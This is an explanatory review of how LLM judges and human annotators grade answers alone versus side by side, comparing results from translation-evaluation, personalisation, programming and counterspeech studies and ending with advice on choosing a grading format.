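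Asking a model how hard an item looks is a poor way to measure difficulty. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) cites an experiment by Raina and Gales on 658 reading-comprehension questions. Direct ratings by an LLM had a rank correlation of only 0.183 with actual difficulty, and comparing the questions in pairs raised it to 0.404. Even a perfect rating would measure how hard a question is to answer, which is weak evidence of how hard its answers are to grade.

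A small trial with human graders is more informative. It should use answers from the systems that the judge will later have to grade, because a set with one very weak system will look easier than it is. A hundred items might be enough for a rough picture, with four measurements:

1. **The real spread in quality.** Two people independently score every answer. The covariance of their scores within each item estimates how much the answers really differ, because independent errors don't contribute to it on average.
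2. **The share of real ties.** This is how often both people consider two answers equally good.
3. **The judge's errors when grading alone.** The judge scores each answer in isolation, and the researchers count how often it orders pairs correctly, reverses them or ties them at small, medium and large gaps. One person's scores should sort the pairs by gap and the other's should check the judge, so that the same human errors don't affect both steps.
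4. **Missing knowledge.** On items with a right answer, the judge grades again with a verified reference. A large improvement means that it lacked knowledge, which rival answers may not supply.

The time people take to compare answers can also indicate how hard a grading task is. Feng and colleagues timed 20 researchers, who took an average of 7.3 minutes to compare two answers from the mixed set and 10.4 minutes to compare two from the same model.

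The spread of human scores among the translations of each sentence is already available from the tournament. But each translation has only one human score, so that spread mixes real differences with the annotators' errors. A second set of human scores for a sample of the 211 sentences would separate the two and show how hard the translations were to tell apart.

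## Translation: side-by-side grading by models and by people

Seeing other translations makes only some judges worse. A 70B judge much like the one in the tournament also got worse in a second experiment, but by less. Other LLM judges ranked translations equally well or better when they saw competing ones, and professional translators agreed with each other more when they saw two translations together.

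### How graders mark errors

In several of these experiments, the grader marks errors, and the score is calculated from them. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), an annotator highlights each error in a translation and assigns it a category, such as accuracy or fluency, and a severity. A common formula deducts 5 points for each major error and 1 for each minor one, so a translation with one major and two minor errors loses 7 points.

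Error Span Annotation (ESA) is quicker. The annotator marks major and minor errors without categories, then chooses an overall score from 0 to 100.

When graders see several translations together, an ESA score can change because a translation looks better or worse than the others, even if the grader marks the same errors. An MQM score can change only if the grader marks different errors.

### Better rankings without better error marking

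The three strong judges that Popov and colleagues tested picked the better of two English–Russian translations at least as often when they saw both as when they saw each one alone. With both in view, they marked fewer errors, and a larger share of those matched errors that experts had marked, but they did not get better at finding errors.

Gemini 3 Flash found 38.9% of the errors that experts had marked when it was given one translation at a time, and 32.5% when it was given two. With two, it also missed more of the serious errors, but the share of its marks that matched an expert's rose from 49.1% to 53.7%. It also ranked the translations better, getting 67.0% of pairs right on accuracy (up from 59.3%) and 73.9% on fluency (up from 67.0%).

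This could be because a ranking depends only on the difference between two translations. If the judge misses a mistake that both translations contain, its error list gets worse but its ranking does not.

The design may favour side-by-side judging, because the experts who supplied the correct answers also saw both translations together. The order of the two translations made no statistically significant difference.

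Popov and colleagues also tested both formats on native Russian speakers with good English but no training in translation. Unlike the models, these annotators found more errors when they saw translations side by side. They caught 39.3% of the errors experts had marked, compared with 31.8% when they saw translations one at a time, and their marks were about as precise in both formats. They also ranked 68.0% of the pairs correctly instead of 65.0%, a difference of only nine pairs out of 300.

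### Every competing translation at once

In *NVIDIA-NeMo's WMT 2025 Metrics Shared Task Submission*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2025) gave all the competing translations of a document to a judge, Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. The data came from WMT 2023, where people had annotated short segments, so the researchers joined the segments of each document and added up the error penalties.

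The judge first marked MQM errors in each translation on its own. It then reviewed each translation again with information about the other translations, given in one of three ways. The table gives Kendall's tau between the judge's scores and the human scores, averaged over English–German, Hebrew–English and Chinese–English.

| Second stage | What the judge sees | What it returns | System-level tau | Document-level tau |
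|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.826 | 0.412 |
| Group scoring | All translations and their marked errors | New scores for all of them | 0.924 | 0.292 |
| Reranking | The same, plus the ranking so far | Any changes to the ranking | 0.832 | 0.406 |
| Scoring one target | One translation, plus the others' marked errors and scores | A new score for that translation | 0.886 | 0.416 |

The paper prints averages of 0.836 and 0.425 for the first row, but its figures for the three language pairs average 0.826 and 0.412. Using the corrected averages, scoring one target (the last row) is a very small gain over the first row at document level, whereas the printed 0.425 makes it look like a small loss.

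Group scoring had the largest effects. It improved the judge's ranking of systems but lowered document-level agreement by more than a quarter. The system-level figures are consistent with 12 systems for two of the language pairs and 15 for the third. If those counts are right and no systems tied, the judge's first-stage scores put 21 of the 237 pairs of systems in the wrong order, and group scoring reduced that to 9.

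The document-level loss may have occurred because group scoring changed the scale from one document to the next, which would hurt only the document-level figure. This is likelier than Yan and colleagues' explanation, that LLMs are still weak at relative evaluation, because a model that compared translations poorly would be unlikely to produce the best ranking of systems in the study.

Document length could produce this result. Human penalties add up, so a long document scores worse than a short one of the same quality. The first stage works the same way, because a formula adds up the errors the judge marks. In group scoring, the judge assigns scores directly instead, and those may not grow with length.

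The losses fit this loosely. Document-level tau fell by 0.064 for English–German, where documents average about three segments. It fell by 0.096 for Hebrew–English, where they average about 20, and by 0.199 for Chinese–English, where they average about 11.

This explanation holds only if the document-level figure compares translations of different documents, which the paper doesn't specify. If the figure compares only translations of the same document, group scoring made the judge worse at the task that side-by-side comparison should help with, and the judge's mistakes averaged out across documents.

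Scoring one target was the safest design. Yan and colleagues suggest that the first-stage scores in the prompt keep the judge close to its original assessment. This design had a negligible advantage at document level, where it gained 0.011 on two language pairs and lost 0.008 on the third. At system level, it put about 15 pairs of systems in the wrong order instead of 21.

The paper concludes that relative evaluation helps only as a second stage, after separate evaluation. But all three designs have that structure, so the study has no one-stage version to compare them with.

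### Evaluating translations separately before comparing them

*TransEvalnia* (Sproat, Zhao and Jones, 2025) compared one-stage with two-stage grading. Its main judge, Qwen2.5-72B, had to pick the better translation in each of 500 pairs from each of six WMT test sets.

In the one-step version, the judge saw both translations, wrote an evaluation of each and named the better one. In the two-step version, it evaluated each translation in a separate call, then saw both translations and both evaluations and chose. A third version interleaved the two evaluations, putting the comments on accuracy next to each other, then those on terminology, and so on. In two other versions, the judge scored each translation alone from 1 to 5, or picked a winner without first writing an evaluation.

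The averages below come from the paper's results for each test set and, except for isolated scoring, cover both orders of presentation.

| Method | Correct choices | Choice changed when the order was swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated scoring | 66.1% | Not applicable |
| One step | 66.4% | 23% |
| Two steps | 67.9% | 16% |
| Two steps, then interleaving | 67.9% | 15% |
| Immediate choice | 69.3% | 27% |

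Showing the judge both translations from the start worked barely better than scoring each one alone. Having the judge evaluate each translation separately before comparing them helped slightly and made it less sensitive to their order.

The effect was larger on English–German than on average. The judge was right in 66.0% of cases when it scored each translation in isolation. Its accuracy fell to 61.7% when it analysed the translations together in one step, and rose to 70.1% in the two-step method, where it analysed them separately before seeing both. Jeong and colleagues saw a similar pattern with weaker judges on adversarial answers.

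Immediate choice was both the most accurate method and the most sensitive to order. Both can be true because a judge that changes its choice when the order is swapped is right in one order and wrong in the other. When the judge made the same choice in both orders, it was right about 76% of the time with immediate choice and 71% with interleaved evaluations. Its reversals therefore roughly indicated which pairs it could not tell apart.

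All these gains over isolated scoring may overstate the benefit of comparison, because isolated scores on a five-point scale tie easily and the researchers probably counted ties as wrong. On a separate set of 47 difficult English–Japanese pairs, isolated scoring was right only 28% of the time, well below chance. Breaking ties at random might therefore have removed much of the difference.

Neither comparative nor isolated scoring worked clearly better for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the two WMT sets where Sproat and colleagues tested it, every comparative method came within three points of isolated scoring.

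### A second translation in a prompt and in a trained metric

*COMET-poly* (Züfle, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to repeating the tournament result, and shares two researchers with that study, Dinh and Niehues. Llama 3.3 70B, a later version of the tournament's 70B judge, scored WMT 2024 translations from 0 to 100. It saw each translation either alone or with another translation of the same sentence, chosen at random or for its similarity.

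| What the judge saw and scored | Pearson correlation | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| One translation alone | 0.266 | 0.199 |
| One translation, with a similar one in view | 0.245 | 0.185 |
| One translation, with a random one in view | 0.236 | 0.169 |
| Two similar translations, scoring both | 0.235 | 0.149 |
| Two random translations, scoring both | 0.229 | 0.135 |

The setup in the last row is nearly the same as a first-round tournament match, but with no later rounds in which winners meet other winners and translations collect extra scores. The judge's Pearson correlation still fell by 14%, compared with 32% in Sandan and colleagues' debiased tournament. So showing this kind of judge a second translation can lower its correlation even without a tournament, though the tournament may have made the loss worse.

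Züfle and colleagues calculated these correlations for each of eleven language pairs and averaged them. They did not group the translations by sentence, so the drop is as ambiguous as the one in the tournament.

With five other translations in view, the Pearson correlation was 0.277 when they were similar and 0.276 when they were random, slightly higher than when the judge saw a translation alone. Kendall's tau was still lower than it was alone, at 0.186 and 0.180. These results fit poorly with the idea that each extra translation simply adds noise, because five should then have hurt the judge more than one.

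This LLM experiment was a secondary part of the paper, which is mainly about COMET, a much smaller model trained specifically to predict human scores for translations. COMET turns the source sentence and the translation into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and a small neural network predicts a score from them. The new version also receives the numbers for another translation and for how it differs from the one being scored. The researchers trained both versions on about 600,000 human scores.

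The second translation helped this trained metric. Its tau rose from 0.079 to 0.127 with a similar translation and to 0.118 with a random one. Its Pearson correlation rose from 0.105 to about 0.16 with either one, and to 0.224 with three similar translations. That was still below the 0.266 that the LLM judge reached alone.

Training may explain the contrast. The metric learned from examples how another translation should affect a score, and it was always trained to predict a human score on a common scale. The LLM judge had only a prompt, which left open how it should use the extra text.

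COMET also had more room to improve than the LLM judge. Züfle and colleagues inspected the largest improvements and found gross failures that the original COMET had missed, such as text left in English, added explanations and refusals to translate. In one case, a system had translated "1/3" as "2/3". The human score was 0.5 out of 100, the original COMET predicted 85.2, and the version given another translation for comparison predicted 2.8. The researchers suggest that the LLM judge didn't benefit because it probably catches most such failures without seeing another translation.

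Even a bad second translation can help the metric, since it can expose errors it doesn't share. For translations in the lower half of human scores, the metric's correlation rose from 0.188 to 0.260 when the second translation was the best available for that sentence, and to 0.275 when it was the worst.

### Professional translators working side by side

In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) tested whether professional translators grade better with two translations in view than with one. They used news texts from WMT 2023 and five pairs of systems for each language pair. They chose systems of similar quality, which makes the comparisons hard.

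Translators graded in three formats: marking MQM errors in one translation at a time, marking them in two translations side by side, and choosing the better of two without marking errors. The same three people graded each translation in all three formats. Krippendorff's alpha measures how well they agreed on which translation was better or whether the two tied, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning complete agreement.

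| | MQM, one at a time | MQM, side by side | Choice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese–English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English–German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese–English | 7.4% | 16.6% | 18.6% |
| Ties, English–German | 6.9% | 11.5% | 16.2% |

Grading translations side by side raised agreement, but the gain was large only for error marking in English–German. It also produced more ties, whereas LLM judges usually give fewer ties when they compare answers.

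A plausible cause of the difference is that a translator who marks errors one translation at a time may penalise a mistake in the first and overlook the same mistake in the second, creating a false gap between them. Seeing both translations together prevents this. LLM judges have the reverse problem, because they often give different translations the same score when grading them separately.

Song and colleagues checked how often translators marked an error consistently when it appeared in two translations. For Chinese–English, translators highlighted the same text in 26.8% of cases when they saw one translation at a time and in 67.5% when they saw the two side by side. For English–German, the figure rose from 45.1% to 78.7%.

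Direct comparison can't explain all of this improvement, because consistency also rose for systems whose translations never appeared together, from 26.8% to 46.9% in Chinese–English and from 45.6% to 63.5% in English–German. Song and colleagues suggest that comparing translations sharpened the translators' standards more generally. But the translators did the one-at-a-time task in 2023 and the other two in 2024, so another year of practice, or having seen the texts before, could also have made them more consistent.

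A system's overall score changed little with the competitor shown beside it. GPT-4's German translations were graded beside those of two competitors, one of them a human translator, and received average penalties of −0.29 and −0.31 on the study's standardised scale, where lower is better. The two competitors were similar in quality, however, so this comparison is a weak test of whether a judge's scores shift with the competitor.

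People who agree more don't necessarily judge more accurately, since two people can notice the same unimportant difference. In Chinese–English translation, though, side-by-side viewing led translators to mark more major accuracy errors. They had previously labelled some of these as terminology or style problems. In a sample of 50 segments from one system, many were errors they had not marked before.

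### Two, three or four translations on the screen

In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) varied how many translations professionals saw together. The annotators marked errors in English–Japanese translations by nine systems and one human, and gave each translation its own score instead of ranking them.

| Translations shown | Seconds per segment | Disagreement between annotators | Disagreement with own earlier score | Stability of system ranking | Errors marked per segment |
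|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 0.802 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 0.786 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 0.813 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 0.797 | 1.6 |

The disagreement figures are average differences in points out of 100. Stability is the average tau between the system ranking from part of the data and the ranking from all of it.

Grading three translations at once gave the best combination of speed and agreement. Annotators worked 31% faster than when they graded one at a time, and the disagreement between them fell from 20.0 to 17.0 points. Grading two at once also saved time, but annotators became less consistent with their own earlier scores, and the system ranking became slightly less stable. The results did not improve steadily as annotators saw more translations, which suggests that some of these differences reflect the particular documents and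 annotators.

The time saving is easier to trust than the gain in agreement. Annotators read the source document once for several translations, so they should work faster. Disagreement may have fallen partly because the scores were closer together. The gap between the best and worst systems' average scores was 22.4 points when annotators saw one translation at a time and 18.7 points when they saw three, a drop of about 17%. Disagreement fell by 15%. Zouhar and colleagues report that the overall spread of scores was similar in every version, which counts against this explanation. However, the stability of the ranking, which doesn't depend on the width of the scale, hardly improved.

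Annotators also gave higher scores and marked fewer errors when they saw several translations. Across the ten sources of translations, the average score was 72.9 with one translation on the screen, 79.7 with two, 76.9 with three and 76.8 with four. Popov and colleagues found the opposite with Russian annotators. These results also fit poorly with the idea that a second translation mainly helps people find errors they would have missed.

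Translations shown side by side affected each other's scores only slightly. A translation lost about half a point on average when stronger ones appeared beside it, far less than the gap between most systems. Its position on the screen and its similarity to the others made little difference. Because the researchers chose at random which translations appeared together, the remaining effect shouldn't favour any system.

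Unlike the tournament's judges, these annotators had instructions that described each part of the scale, and they could change earlier scores. A score of 65 to 80, for instance, meant that the translation conveyed nearly all of the meaning and needed light proofreading.

Such instructions can reduce disagreement among annotators as much as showing them a second translation. In a smaller trial, annotators saw one translation at a time, with either the old ESA instructions or new ones that added a tutorial and a more detailed scale. Their disagreement was 15.9 points with the old instructions and 13.4 with the new ones, a drop nearly as large as the one from showing three translations. A prompt that defines its scale might also make an LLM judge more consistent, but this trial tested only people.

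Even in the one-at-a-time condition, the human annotators saw the other translations of the same document on other screens and could remember them. An LLM judge scoring in isolation has no memory of earlier calls, so a second translation gives it a basis for comparison that the human annotators already partly had.

### Joint and separate evaluation

Zouhar and colleagues explain the benefit of comparison with an idea from the behavioural scientist Christopher Hsee (1996). He distinguished separate evaluation, where people see one option, from joint evaluation, where they see several. Some features mean little to people unless they can compare options.

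Hsee's best-known example compares two music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries that is like new and one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People shown only one of them will pay more if it is the like-new one, because a torn cover is obviously a defect and few people know how many entries a music dictionary should have. People shown both will pay more for the larger one.

A clumsy phrase in a translation is noticeable on its own, but a missing detail is easier to spot when another translation includes it. We would therefore expect translators to mark more accuracy errors when they grade side by side, as Song and colleagues' translators did for Chinese–English.

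Joint evaluation changes which features graders weigh, and it improves a grade only if the newly visible feature matters. The number of entries in a dictionary matters. A translator's choice between two equally good words matters little, but seeing the translations side by side makes it just as visible. Joint evaluation can therefore explain why careful graders improve and why a judge that treats every difference as a difference in quality makes mistakes.

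### Is translation too simple to gain from comparison?

The experiments with people make this hard to believe. Translators who saw one translation at a time barely agreed on which of two was better, with an alpha of about 0.2, and they agreed more when they saw both. The texts came from systems of similar quality, so the result is weaker evidence about obviously good and bad translations, but judges are often used to choose between similar systems.

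The easiest language pair, English–Spanish, doesn't support the idea that comparison helps least on simple tasks either. WMT's organisers described the best English–Spanish systems of 2024 as close to flawless, yet Qwen2.5-72B gained most from two-step comparison on this pair in the tests by Sproat and colleagues, rising from 72.6% with isolated scoring to 77.9%. Ties may have inflated the gain, since near-flawless translations tend to get the same isolated score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not show the same gain.

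The difficulty of the translations also can't explain the group scoring results of Yan and colleagues. With group scoring, the judge got better at ranking systems but worse at the document level. Both measures used the same judge and the same translations, so the difference has to come from what counts as good performance on each measure.

The choice of measure could also explain the other LLM results. Popov et al. and Sproat et al. asked which of two translations of the same text was better, and comparison mostly helped or made no difference. The 70B judges lost agreement on a measure that also compares scores for different sentences. The trained metric gained on that measure, but it had learned to keep its scores on a common scale. This explanation is an inference from different models and datasets, because no experiment has yet measured both kinds of agreement for the same 70B judge.

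The original idea is easier to defend in a weaker form, in which a judge that already recognises gross errors without help gains little from seeing another translation. The failures that COMET learned to catch are consistent with this. It would explain why a strong judge gains nothing from comparison, but not why the judge gets worse.

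## Tasks where seeing other answers raised agreement

*MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) tested eight LLM judges on whether answers in 47 language varieties read as if a native speaker had written them. One prompt, adapted to each country, is about how to ask politely for a second helping at a family gathering. Llama 3.3 70B became much better at grading these open-ended answers when it saw two at once, although when grading translations it agreed less with humans if it saw a second one.

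Human raters graded each answer from 1 to 5 for fluency, tone, local tone or local accuracy. The judges had to give the same grades, using a written description of each grade. They graded an answer alone, alone after reading three graded examples, or beside another answer to the same prompt.

In the table, macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the five grades, so rare grades count as much as common ones. Preference accuracy is the share of answer pairs for which the judge's grades give the same result as the human grades, either a win for the same answer or a tie.

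| Judge | Macro-F1: alone | With examples | Side by side | Preference: alone | With examples | Side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 23.1 | 31.2 | 35.5 | 40.5% | 39.4% | 57.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.9 | 30.5 | 37.5 | 37.4% | 38.6% | 55.3% |
| o3 | 26.5 | 27.9 | 35.4 | 45.1% | 44.7% | 58.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.2 | 33.8 | 38.5 | 41.7% | 44.0% | 59.2% |
| Average of all eight | 26.5 | 30.6 | 35.9 | 41.5% | 41.7% | 56.8% |

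Every judge did best when it saw two answers side by side, gaining up to 12.4 points in Macro-F1 over scoring each answer alone. Graded examples helped the judges choose the right grade but hardly helped them tell which answer was better. A second answer helped with both, even though it came without a grade.

The Macro-F1 gain is more surprising, because Macro-F1 requires grades to mean the same thing on every prompt. On translations, Llama 3.3 70B's agreement fell on a measure with a similar requirement. The scale may explain the difference, since five grades leave a judge less room to drift between prompts than scores from 0 to 100.

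The human raters also saw both answers together, so some of the side-by-side judges' gain in agreement may come from judging the same way the raters did.

### Errors that a second answer exposes

Some errors are hard to notice because nothing in the answer looks wrong. *PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges notice when an assistant misuses what it knows about a user. In one example, a user who has repeatedly mentioned her daughter's severe peanut allergy asks whether the girl could use a gym's nutrition station. The bad response recommends the station and ignores the allergy.

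The benchmark has 403 pairs of responses. In each pair, one response uses the conversation history properly, and the other contains one deliberate error but is otherwise similar in completeness and style. The researchers therefore know the right choice from how they built the pair, and people also checked a sample.

Five judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, read the full conversation. When they scored each response alone from 1 to 5, the proper response scored higher in 63.0% of pairs and the two tied in 35.9%. When they chose between the two responses, they picked the proper one 89.0% of the time, averaged over both presentation orders.

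Most of this gap comes from ties. Splitting them evenly between the two responses raises agreement for isolated scoring to about 81% and narrows the gap from 26 points to 8. Isolated scoring put the wrong response ahead in 1.1% of pairs, while pairwise choice picked it in 11.0%.

Comparing answers still gave the judges information about the tied pairs. Even if pairwise choice was right on every pair where isolated scoring gave the two answers different scores, it must have been right on at least (89.0 − 64.1)/35.9, or 69%, of the tied pairs.

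These pairs suit comparison unusually well because the deliberate error is the main difference between the responses. Ordinary answers differ in many ways, and the judge has to work out which differences matter. Choosing the better response also doesn't show whether that response is acceptable. When judges classified responses one at a time, the four with published individual results recognised 32% to 67% of the errors.

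The crowd method of Zhang and colleagues also relies on contrast. Before the final decision, the judge compares each candidate with extra model-written answers. The method keeps only the explanations of comparisons that a candidate lost, and a model removes the verdicts from these explanations before the judge reads them.

In one example, the task was to classify the sentiment of a tweet in which someone is thankful for the wonderful people in their life. Answer A was "positive", with an explanation citing the words "grateful" and "amazing experiences", which aren't in the tweet. Answer B was only "Positive". An ordinary pairwise judge preferred A for its explanation. When the judge compared A with an extra answer, it identified the invented quotations, and with that criticism in the prompt it chose B.

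GPT-4o judged more accurately when the explanations in its prompt came from comparisons the candidates had lost than when they came from wins. With 16 explanations of losses, its average accuracy on five benchmarks was 79.2%, and removing the verdicts from them raised it to 80.3%. With 16 explanations of wins, its accuracy was 76.5%, no better than the 76.7% it reached by voting 16 times without any extra answers. Explanations of losses tend to describe specific faults, while explanations of wins are often brief, so the gain probably comes from the faults that the comparisons reveal.

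The method's largest gain over voting was on EvalBias, a set of pairs designed to trigger judges' biases, where GPT-4o's accuracy was 85.0% with the method and 75.5% with voting. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain over voting was about 2 points. Four other judges' average gains over a single verdict ranged from 3.5 to 8.7 points, but these judges were not compared with voting. All these figures measure the benefit of showing extra answers to a judge that could already see both candidates.

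### Choosing among solutions in mathematics and code

A model can often improve its results by writing several solutions to a problem and having a judge pick one. Because the solutions can be checked, experiments on this method measure how often the chosen solution is correct rather than how closely the judge agrees with people.

In *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026), models usually wrote 16 solutions and then judged them. The isolated judge scored each solution from 1 to 10, and the highest score won. The side-by-side judge scored two solutions at a time on the same scale. The first pairs were random, and later pairs matched solutions with similar records.

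The final ranking uses each solution's share of wins, weighted by the difference between the two scores. A 9–3 win counts six times as much as a 6–5 win. Because only the difference within a match matters, solutions aren't penalised when the judge scores their match more harshly than others. Sandan and colleagues' tournament averages the scores themselves, so harsher scoring in one match can lower the ranking of the solutions in that match.

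On CodeContests, a set of programming problems, side-by-side judging raised the share of correct choices from 66.1% to 73.3% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 39.4% to 46.1% for Qwen3-4B. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among eight proposed fixes for each of 300 real software issues. Its chosen fix worked for 28.3% of issues with isolated scoring and 33.3% with side-by-side judging, a difference of 15 issues. The first fix Gemini had written worked for 26.3%.

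Isolated scores often hit the top of the scale. On one problem, the isolated judge gave 12 of the 16 solutions a perfect 10, though only four were correct, and it picked a program that was too slow for large inputs. When it compared solutions, it picked a correct one that used a faster method. On another problem, the isolated judge made an outright mistake, giving a wrong solution 10 and the only correct one 8. It picked the correct one when it compared them.

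The side-by-side judge made up to three comparisons per solution, while the isolated judge scored each solution once. Comparison still did better when Singh and colleagues matched the total number of model calls. With 64 calls, Qwen3-4B averaged about 45% on the programming benchmarks with comparison and 33% with isolated scoring. But the isolated method used its extra calls to write more solutions. Averaging several isolated scores for each solution would have been a closer control.

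Choosing among solutions by comparing them raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on hard programming problems from 40.2% to 63.9%, while its accuracy on easy ones was already 99.3%. The starting figures are the success rates of a single solution with no judge. Any good judge would help more on hard problems, because more of the solutions are wrong, so these results are not clear evidence that comparison in particular helps most on complex tasks.

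*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* separates the effect of comparison from the effect of the grading criteria. It uses five judges to assess solutions on five aspects, such as logical soundness. In the isolated version, each judge approves or rejects each solution, and the solution with the most approvals wins. In the pairwise version, the same judges vote between two solutions at a time in a knockout tournament. A third version also has five votes per match, but each vote is for the better solution, with no aspect specified.

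The table shows the results for GPT-5.2's solutions, judged by GPT-5-mini. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions, and Humanity's Last Exam is a set of difficult academic questions.

| Task | Isolated, by aspect | Pairwise, by aspect | Pairwise, general question |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 78.0% | 82.7% | 69.3% |
| HMMT | 36.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12.7% | 15.0% | 11.0% |
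| Finding a legal chess move | 62.0% | 70.0% | 61.7% |
| Finding a strong chess move (score in pawns) | 1.86 | 1.98 | 1.52 |

With the same criteria, comparison beat isolated approval on all five tasks, and the same was true for solutions written by the two other models. But the general pairwise question did worse than isolated approval by aspect in nine of the ten cases tested, so seeing two solutions usually didn't make up for the lack of specific criteria.

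Some of the gain from comparison comes from how the isolated method handles ties. It scores each answer with five yes-or-no votes, which give only six possible totals, and it breaks ties at random. The pairwise version also reads up to about four times as much text, partly because it judges every pair in both orders.

### Scoring answers to different questions together

Judges can also gain from seeing answers to other questions, which isn't comparative context as defined here. In an early example, *BatchEval* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4 score ten texts in one prompt. It drew each group of ten from the whole dataset, so most of the texts in a group answered different questions. It reshuffled the texts into new groups for each of five rounds and averaged the scores.

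On a set of dialogue replies, scores from a judge that saw other answers had an average Pearson correlation of 0.752 with human ratings. The best method that scored each reply in isolation reached 0.700, with graded examples in its prompt. It averaged 20 scores per reply, so it already had the benefit of repeated scoring.

The correlation depended on which replies were grouped together. The correlation of 0.752 came from groups that deliberately mixed good and bad replies. Random groups reached 0.731, and groups of similar quality reached only 0.671, which is below the best method that scored replies in isolation. Yuan and colleagues attributed these differences to the judge scoring whole groups too high or too low.

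This is good evidence that other answers can shift a judge's scale, as may have happened in the translation tournament. Competing translations of one sentence are often similar in quality, so they resemble the groups that did worst here.

On a second dialogue dataset, agreement rose and then fell as the group size increased from one to ten, although averaging five rounds delayed the fall. The small Llama 2 13B benefited only from groups of two or three. Newer models handle long prompts better, so the largest useful group size is probably higher now.

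Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, scored several chains of reasoning together to train a model that finds the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. They had no correct labels, so they used a language model's own probabilities to score each guess about where the first error was:

score = log P(step *j* is wrong) + sum of log P(step *t* is right) for every earlier step *t*

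Suppose the guess is that step 3 contains the first error. If the model gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 that the first two steps are right and 0.7 that the third is wrong, the score is log(0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7), or log 0.504. Joint scoring puts about 13 solutions in the same prompt, each already marked with a guess, so the earlier solutions act as examples for the later ones.

This could give a very high joint score when every solution had the same label, such as "no errors" or "wrong from the first step", regardless of where the real errors were. This is probably because a language model that has just read a dozen identical labels assigns a high probability to another. The researchers added a penalty that applies when more than about three quarters of the guesses, by weight, fall into these two categories.

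The trained model did better than the same language model judging each solution without training. Its F1, which here combines accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions, rose from 49.8 to 58.3 on the easiest of four problem sets and from 26.6 to 39.8 on the hardest. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of joint scoring from that of training. Joint scoring was used only during training, and the finished model reads one solution at a time.

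### A task with no consistent gain

Counterspeech means replying to a hateful message to challenge it, rather than removing it. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026) tested how well 12 open models judged the relevance, coherence, aggressiveness and suitability of such replies. The models either scored each reply or chose between two, with ties allowed. The researchers converted the scores into choices so that both formats could be compared on the same pairs with the same measure, Cohen's kappa.

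Neither format was consistently better. For pairs of replies to the same message, the difference across all models, prompts and qualities was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.073).

This average combines large gains and large losses from comparison. On coherence, Qwen 2.5 72B's kappa fell from 0.35 with isolated scores to 0.25 when it chose between replies directly, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. Comparison helped Command R+ 104B, whose isolated scores carried no information because it gave every reply the same coherence score. Its kappa rose from 0 to about 0.2.

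The test may favour isolated scoring because the correct choices came from experts' scores for the replies, not from experts comparing them. The judges also had to answer without writing out their reasoning. They did little better than chance on suitability in either format when the replies were to the same message.

### What the gains have in common

Coarse scores explain much, but not all, of the advantage of comparison in the personalisation and programming tests. The baseline that Yuan and colleagues used scored answers in isolation and averaged 20 scores, so it should have produced few ties. Scoring in groups still beat this baseline when the judge could give only whole numbers in each round, with a correlation of 0.739. Allowing decimals raised the correlation by only 0.013.

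Comparison might instead help because the grading standard is unclear. Whitehouse and colleagues tested this by removing the descriptions of the five grades.

| Average Macro-F1 of eight judges | Isolated scoring | Side-by-side scoring | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without grade descriptions | 22.3 | 35.2 | 13.0 |
| With grade descriptions | 26.5 | 35.9 | 9.4 |

The descriptions closed about a quarter of the gap, so an unclear standard explains part of the gain. They narrowed the gap in preference accuracy only from 16.7 to 15.3 points. Better descriptions might narrow the gaps further, but these were already detailed and written for each type of question.

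The remaining explanation is that comparing answers helps the judge notice details it would otherwise miss. This fits the invented quotations in the tweet example and the wrong program that scored 10 when the judge saw it alone. If the explanation is right, comparison should fail when the visible differences don't matter.

Every pair in the personalisation test contained a real error, and many solutions in the mathematics and programming tests were wrong. Experts gave equal coherence scores to about half of the counterspeech pairs, much as they did with translations at WMT 2022, so those pairs had no difference in quality for a comparison to reveal.

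## Choosing a grading format

The best grading format can depend on what the scores are for, even when the judge and the answers are the same. Someone choosing which of four translations to publish needs to know which answer is best for each item. Someone buying a chatbot needs to know which system writes better answers on average. Someone checking a translated manual needs a fixed standard, so that a 60 on page 3 means the same as a 60 on page 300.

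| Purpose | What to measure | Format to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the best answer to one item | How much better the judge's picks are than random ones | Pairwise choice or a ranked list, if isolated scores often tie |
| Rank systems | Whether the systems come out in the human order | Isolated scoring, or comparisons in which every system meets the same opponents |
| Apply a fixed standard across items | Pooled agreement, and whether scores are too high or too low overall | Isolated scoring with a written scale |

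These are only starting points, and a small trial can overturn them.

Landesberg gives rough targets for picking answers. With four answers per prompt, a judge needed a within-item correlation of about 0.42 to recover half of the possible gain over a random choice, and about 0.76 to recover three quarters. These figures come from one dataset, so other tasks may need higher or lower correlations.

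Adjusting a judge's scores afterwards can help when grading answers against a fixed standard, but not when choosing between answers. Landesberg rescaled the scores of five judges with a curve that never reversed their order. Pooled correlation rose by about 23% on average, but recovery hardly changed because each judge still preferred the same answers.

### What to find out about the judge

Three facts narrow the choice further: how well the judge does alone, how often it ties, and how close the answers are in quality.

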